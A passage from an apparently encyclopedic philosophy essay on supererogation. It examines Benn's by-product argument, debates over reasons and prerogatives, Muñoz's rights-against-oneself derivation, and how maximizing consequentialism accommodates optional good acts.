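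Benn reports that Kagan also has doubts about Heyd's appeal to autonomy and about the argument in general. Kagan requires that a defence of permissions not permit too much, which is a problem for the argument. If free giving is so valuable, there is a reason to make pressing the button optional as well. Heyd admits that people who base supererogation on autonomy and altruism have "no easy criteria for establishing the limits of duty".

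The thought experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it removes more than optional good acts. In a world where duty is easy and never conflicts with anyone's goals, nobody needs courage to do it or gives up anything they care about, and the lack of courage and sacrifice may be why something seems to be missing.

### Supererogation as a by-product

Benn believes in supererogation but thinks that this is the wrong way to defend it. Benn argues that many supererogatory acts are by-products of other moral commitments, which people hold whether or not they care about supererogation. Spandrels, the triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome, are by-products in a similar way, because anyone who puts a dome on arches ends up with them. The spandrels in St Mark's in Venice are beautifully decorated, and a visitor might wrongly suppose that the builders made them for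 the sake of the decoration. Some biologists also explain the human chin as a by-product of how two parts of the lower jaw develop.

Her first example is forbearing to press a right. Some rights to do something are paired with a right not to do it. A judge who has no discretion over sentencing has the right to impose the legal sentence, but no right not to. A lender has both a right to be repaid and a right to waive the debt, so waiving it is optional. It is also often morally better than insisting on payment. So anyone who believes in paired rights over things that matter already believes that some optional acts are morally better than the alternative.

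Someone might object that we can't tell whether waiving the debt is optional until we know how much good it would do. Benn answers that a debt wouldn't be a debt if it lapsed whenever cancelling it would be good.

Maximizers have to accept something very like this, though. Suppose the borrower would gain 10 units from keeping the money and the lender would lose 4. Waiving the debt raises the total by 6, so the maximizing rule requires it. If the borrower would gain only 3, the rule forbids waiving the debt. A maximizer can support laws that let lenders insist on payment, since people might otherwise stop lending, but these laws wouldn't make it morally permissible to insist when waiving the debt would raise the total.

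The comparative prerogative from the previous section does better. It gives the option that leaves the agent better off two extra units of weight for each unit of difference. Insisting on payment gets 8 extra units, which is more than the 6 that waiving adds to the total, so the lender may do either, and waiving is supererogatory. But a lender so rich that she would lose only 1 unit by waiving the debt has to waive it. A judge usually loses nothing by showing mercy, so mercy is either required or wrong unless the totals tie. Benn thinks mercy can be supererogatory even when the full punishment is just, and the maximizer's prerogative doesn't allow for this.

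Her argument also depends on what a right is. Some people think that neo-Nazis had a right to march in Skokie, Illinois, but that it was wrong to march. Benn replies that this right may be only a legal one, or that marching may be bad without being impermissible. Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, makes the general point that a right against interference doesn't make an act permissible. If we all promised not to stop a sect's members from feeding their children a harmful herb, it would still be wrong for them to feed it to their children. So Benn needs rights that include a moral permission to insist on payment, and a maximizer will deny that anyone has such rights.

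Benn's second example is volunteering for a burden that a group can't split. A man needs a kidney, and any of his four sisters could give him one. They can't all be required to donate, because he needs only one, and nothing singles out any particular sister. Benn concludes that donating is optional for each sister, and better than not donating because it saves the brother and spares the other sisters.

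This argument overlooks the possibility that each sister has a duty to donate *if nobody else will*. Without such a duty, all four could refuse, and their brother would die without anyone having done anything wrong. Benn's second version avoids this problem. Suppose one sister has a duty to donate, either because she has the least to lose or because she lost a fair lottery. Another sister could still offer to take her place. It is hard to believe that such an offer would always be required, wrong or morally bad.

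Suppose that each sister would lose 8 units by donating. If one sister takes another's place, the total stays the same, so a maximizer can agree that volunteering is permissible but not that it is better. Under the maximizing rule, volunteering is wrong if the volunteer would lose 9 units and required if she would lose 7. The prerogative removes this requirement, so volunteering is supererogatory when the volunteer has less to lose than the sister she replaces. But volunteering is still wrong when she has more to lose, which is when it seems most generous.

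Benn shows that people who reject supererogation also have to give up some ordinary beliefs about rights and sharing burdens, but she doesn't claim to refute act-consequentialism. Her argument is more persuasive to undecided readers than to committed maximizers, who have already given up those beliefs.

### Whether reasons are enough

The doctor isn't waiving a debt or taking someone else's turn, so neither of Benn's examples explains why staying at home is permissible. Many philosophers hope to explain this using only reasons for and against acts. Some go further and try to reduce all of ethics to reasons, a programme known as "Reasons First". Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz argue that supererogation is a counterexample to Reasons First.

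One conclusion drawn from the case of the half-hearted rescue is that something must justify doing nothing without making it a better thing to do. This could be a special kind of reason, one that justifies an act without counting in its favour. But according to most accounts of reasons, including T. M. Scanlon's, a reason is something that counts in favour of an act, so something that only justifies an act isn't a reason.

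Tucker suggests a compromise, on which some reasons favour an act slightly but justify it much more strongly. The doctor's loss of 8 units is a plausible example, because it counts in favour of staying. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz have two replies. First, the loss's extra justifying strength is an additional feature that doesn't follow from its counting in favour of staying. Second, some justifications don't favour anything. The fact that your spare kidney is yours helps to justify keeping it, but doesn't count against giving it away.

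On Raz's account, which also relies on reasons, the doctor has conclusive reason to go but also a second-order permission to disregard that reason. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz object that this account faces what they call the *shadow paradox*, in which whatever is strong enough to make refusing permissible may also prevent the sacrifice from being better. If the doctor has a decisive reason to disregard the villagers' needs, it is hard to see why going would be the better choice. Raz could reply that the doctor is only *permitted* to disregard them and has no reason to do so, but that permission would itself be a purely permissive element.

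Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "reason". If the doctor's loss can justify staying more strongly than it favours staying, a theory needs both strengths, whether or not we call them two strengths of one reason.

A defender of the dual-ranking view can still reply that prerogatives are unnecessary, because the doctor has a strong non-moral reason to avoid the loss. In *All Reasons Are Moral*, Muñoz (2018) argues that prerogatives based in rights explain optional acts better than a special "non-moral" significance for self-interest. The two explanations have different implications for someone who wouldn't miss their spare kidney at all. This person has to donate if only self-interest can justify keeping the kidney, but may not have to if it matters that the kidney is theirs.

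### Deriving the permission from rights

Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert treat prerogatives as basic. Muñoz thinks we can derive them from rights if we assume that people have the same rights against themselves as they have against others.

In his main example, Amanda can save Bert, a stranger trapped in a collapsing building, by holding open an escape route, but this will crush her arms. If the only way to save him were to crush the arms of a bystander, Clayton, she would need Clayton's consent. Kagan constructed an argument in 1989 that treats Amanda's own arms in the same way:

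1. If Amanda decides to make the sacrifice, she consents to it and waives her right against herself. So she may make it.
2. If she doesn't consent, making the sacrifice would violate her right, so it would be wrong. So she doesn't have to make it.

Kagan later rejected this argument, and Muñoz agrees that it fails as it stands. Saving Bert would be supererogatory, so it wouldn't be wrong, even if Amanda decides against it. The second step has to explain why she may refuse, but it can't imply that the sacrifice would be wrong.

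Muñoz first considers a prize behind a door rigged with a bomb that switches itself off whenever you come near. Since the bomb can't hurt you, it gives you no reason to stay away. Similarly, Amanda's right lapses as soon as she decides to crush her arms, so it can't be a reason against doing so. But if she keeps her arms, she hasn't waived the right, and she can appeal to it when someone demands to know why she didn't save Bert, saying that they are her arms and she isn't willing to give them up. Her right therefore does what a prerogative is supposed to do, which is to justify refusing without counting against the sacrifice.

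Marcus Singer raised the best-known objection to rights against oneself. If you have a duty to yourself, you can release yourself from it, but a duty you can escape whenever you like doesn't seem to be a duty. Muñoz answers that people often release themselves from obligations, as when a student who has to sit an exam drops the course. Kagan objects that a right you can't violate can't protect you from yourself. Muñoz replies that such a right only has to protect you from morality's demands.

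The derivation also handles the button case well. The doctor's finger belongs to the doctor as much as the doctor's life does, which might seem to permit refusing to press the button, but rights against other people have limits. If the only way to cure the villagers were to grab a stranger's hand and push it against the button, that would probably be permissible, but dragging the stranger to the village to catch the disease wouldn't be. If the doctor has the same rights as the stranger, with the same limits, the doctor has to press the button but doesn't have to go to the village.

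It also explains why rights and prerogatives belong together. On W. D. Ross's theory, as Muñoz reads it, other people may not take your kidney for the greater good, but you must hand it over if someone else needs it even slightly more than you do, so your right to it has little point.

Maximizers won't accept the starting point, since they think it is permissible to crush Clayton's arms if that does the most good. They could include rights in their ranking by treating violations as very bad consequences, and Muñoz thinks that even rights understood in this way can be prerogatives. But changing the ranking isn't enough to make room for supererogation. Suppose that violating a right counts as a loss of 50 units. Forcing the doctor to go to the village is then wrong, because the total falls from 22 to −28. But a doctor who goes willingly waives the right, so the total is still 22. Staying at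 home totals 10, so the maximizing rule still requires the doctor to go. The maximizer also has to let a right that the doctor *hasn't* waived make it permissible to stay, which changes the rule for permissibility as well as the ranking.

### What each theory starts from

None of these accounts treats being supererogatory as a basic property of acts:

| Account | What makes an act supererogatory |
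|---|---|
| McNamara | Which acts are acceptable, how they rank, and facts about praise and blame |
| Benn | Other commitments, such as paired rights and fair ways of sharing burdens |
| Hurka and Shubert | Reasons and basic prerogatives |
| Muñoz | Reasons and waivable rights against oneself |
| Dual ranking | A moral ranking and an overall ranking |
| Maximizing with a prerogative | Total welfare and a permission to avoid losses |

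Heyd comes closest to treating supererogation as basic, because he takes the value of free giving as a reason to limit duty. But he too explains what makes acts supererogatory in terms of other things, such as altruistic intentions and the agent's freedom from any requirement. If deriving supererogation from something else is a fault, then nearly everyone who believes in supererogation shares it, so it can't be a special objection to maximizers.

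This doesn't show that every derivation is a good one. Benn collects three complaints from Heyd and Dancy about theories that make too little of supererogation: they turn it into a kind of duty, imply that people need an excuse for not doing it, or reduce it to something merely permitted. A maximizer who adds a prerogative avoids all three. Going to the village isn't a duty, the doctor who stays doesn't need an excuse, and going is better by 12 units. Benn would add that an act is no less admirable for being a by-product, just as the spandrels in Venice are no less beautiful for resulting from the arches.

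The disagreement is about what a theory may start from. If it starts only from total welfare and the rule that nothing short of the best is permissible, it leaves no room for supererogatory acts. Adding a permission to avoid losses makes room for them, but the maximizer then has to defend that permission. Hurka and Shubert can consistently leave prerogatives unexplained because they never claimed that permissibility depends on consequences alone. Muñoz can support his prerogatives by pointing to rights that most people already accept for other reasons. A maximizer who borrows Scheffler's appeal to people's natural concern for their own projects still has to answer Kagan's objection to it.
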